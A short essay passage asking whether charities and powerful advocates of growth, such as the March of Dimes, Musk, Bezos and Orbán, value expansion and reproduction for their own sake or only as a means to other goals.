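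Charities occasionally face something close to a test of whether they would give up expansion if they could achieve their goal without it. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. It could have closed after a successful vaccine arrived in 1955, but it turned to birth defects instead. Its staff may have wanted to keep the organisation going, or they may have cared about sick children in general and only started with polio. Their decision fits both explanations, so we can't tell what they valued even from a case this clear.

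### What powerful advocates of growth want

Some powerful people today say they want a larger population or settlements in space. Elon Musk has warned that low birth rates threaten civilisation, and he wants a self-sustaining city on Mars so that consciousness would survive a disaster on Earth. Jeff Bezos has imagined a trillion people living throughout the solar system, who would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. Both men value growth at least partly as a means, Musk to survival and Bezos to great art and science.

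Others care more about whose children there are. When Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, announced in 2019 that mothers of four or more would pay no income tax for life, he said the country needed Hungarian children rather than immigrants. This is closer to wanting reproduction, since he was asking for successors of a particular kind. But he might have wanted them to preserve the language and customs, or to stay in office.

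These are public statements, and Hanson would expect them to sound admirable whatever the speakers wanted. Actions are only slightly more informative. Musk has at least a dozen children, which could reflect his worries about population, a wish for descendants or just a liking for children. A more precise question for Bezos is whether he would still want a trillion people if a billion with better schools could produce as many Mozarts and Einsteins.
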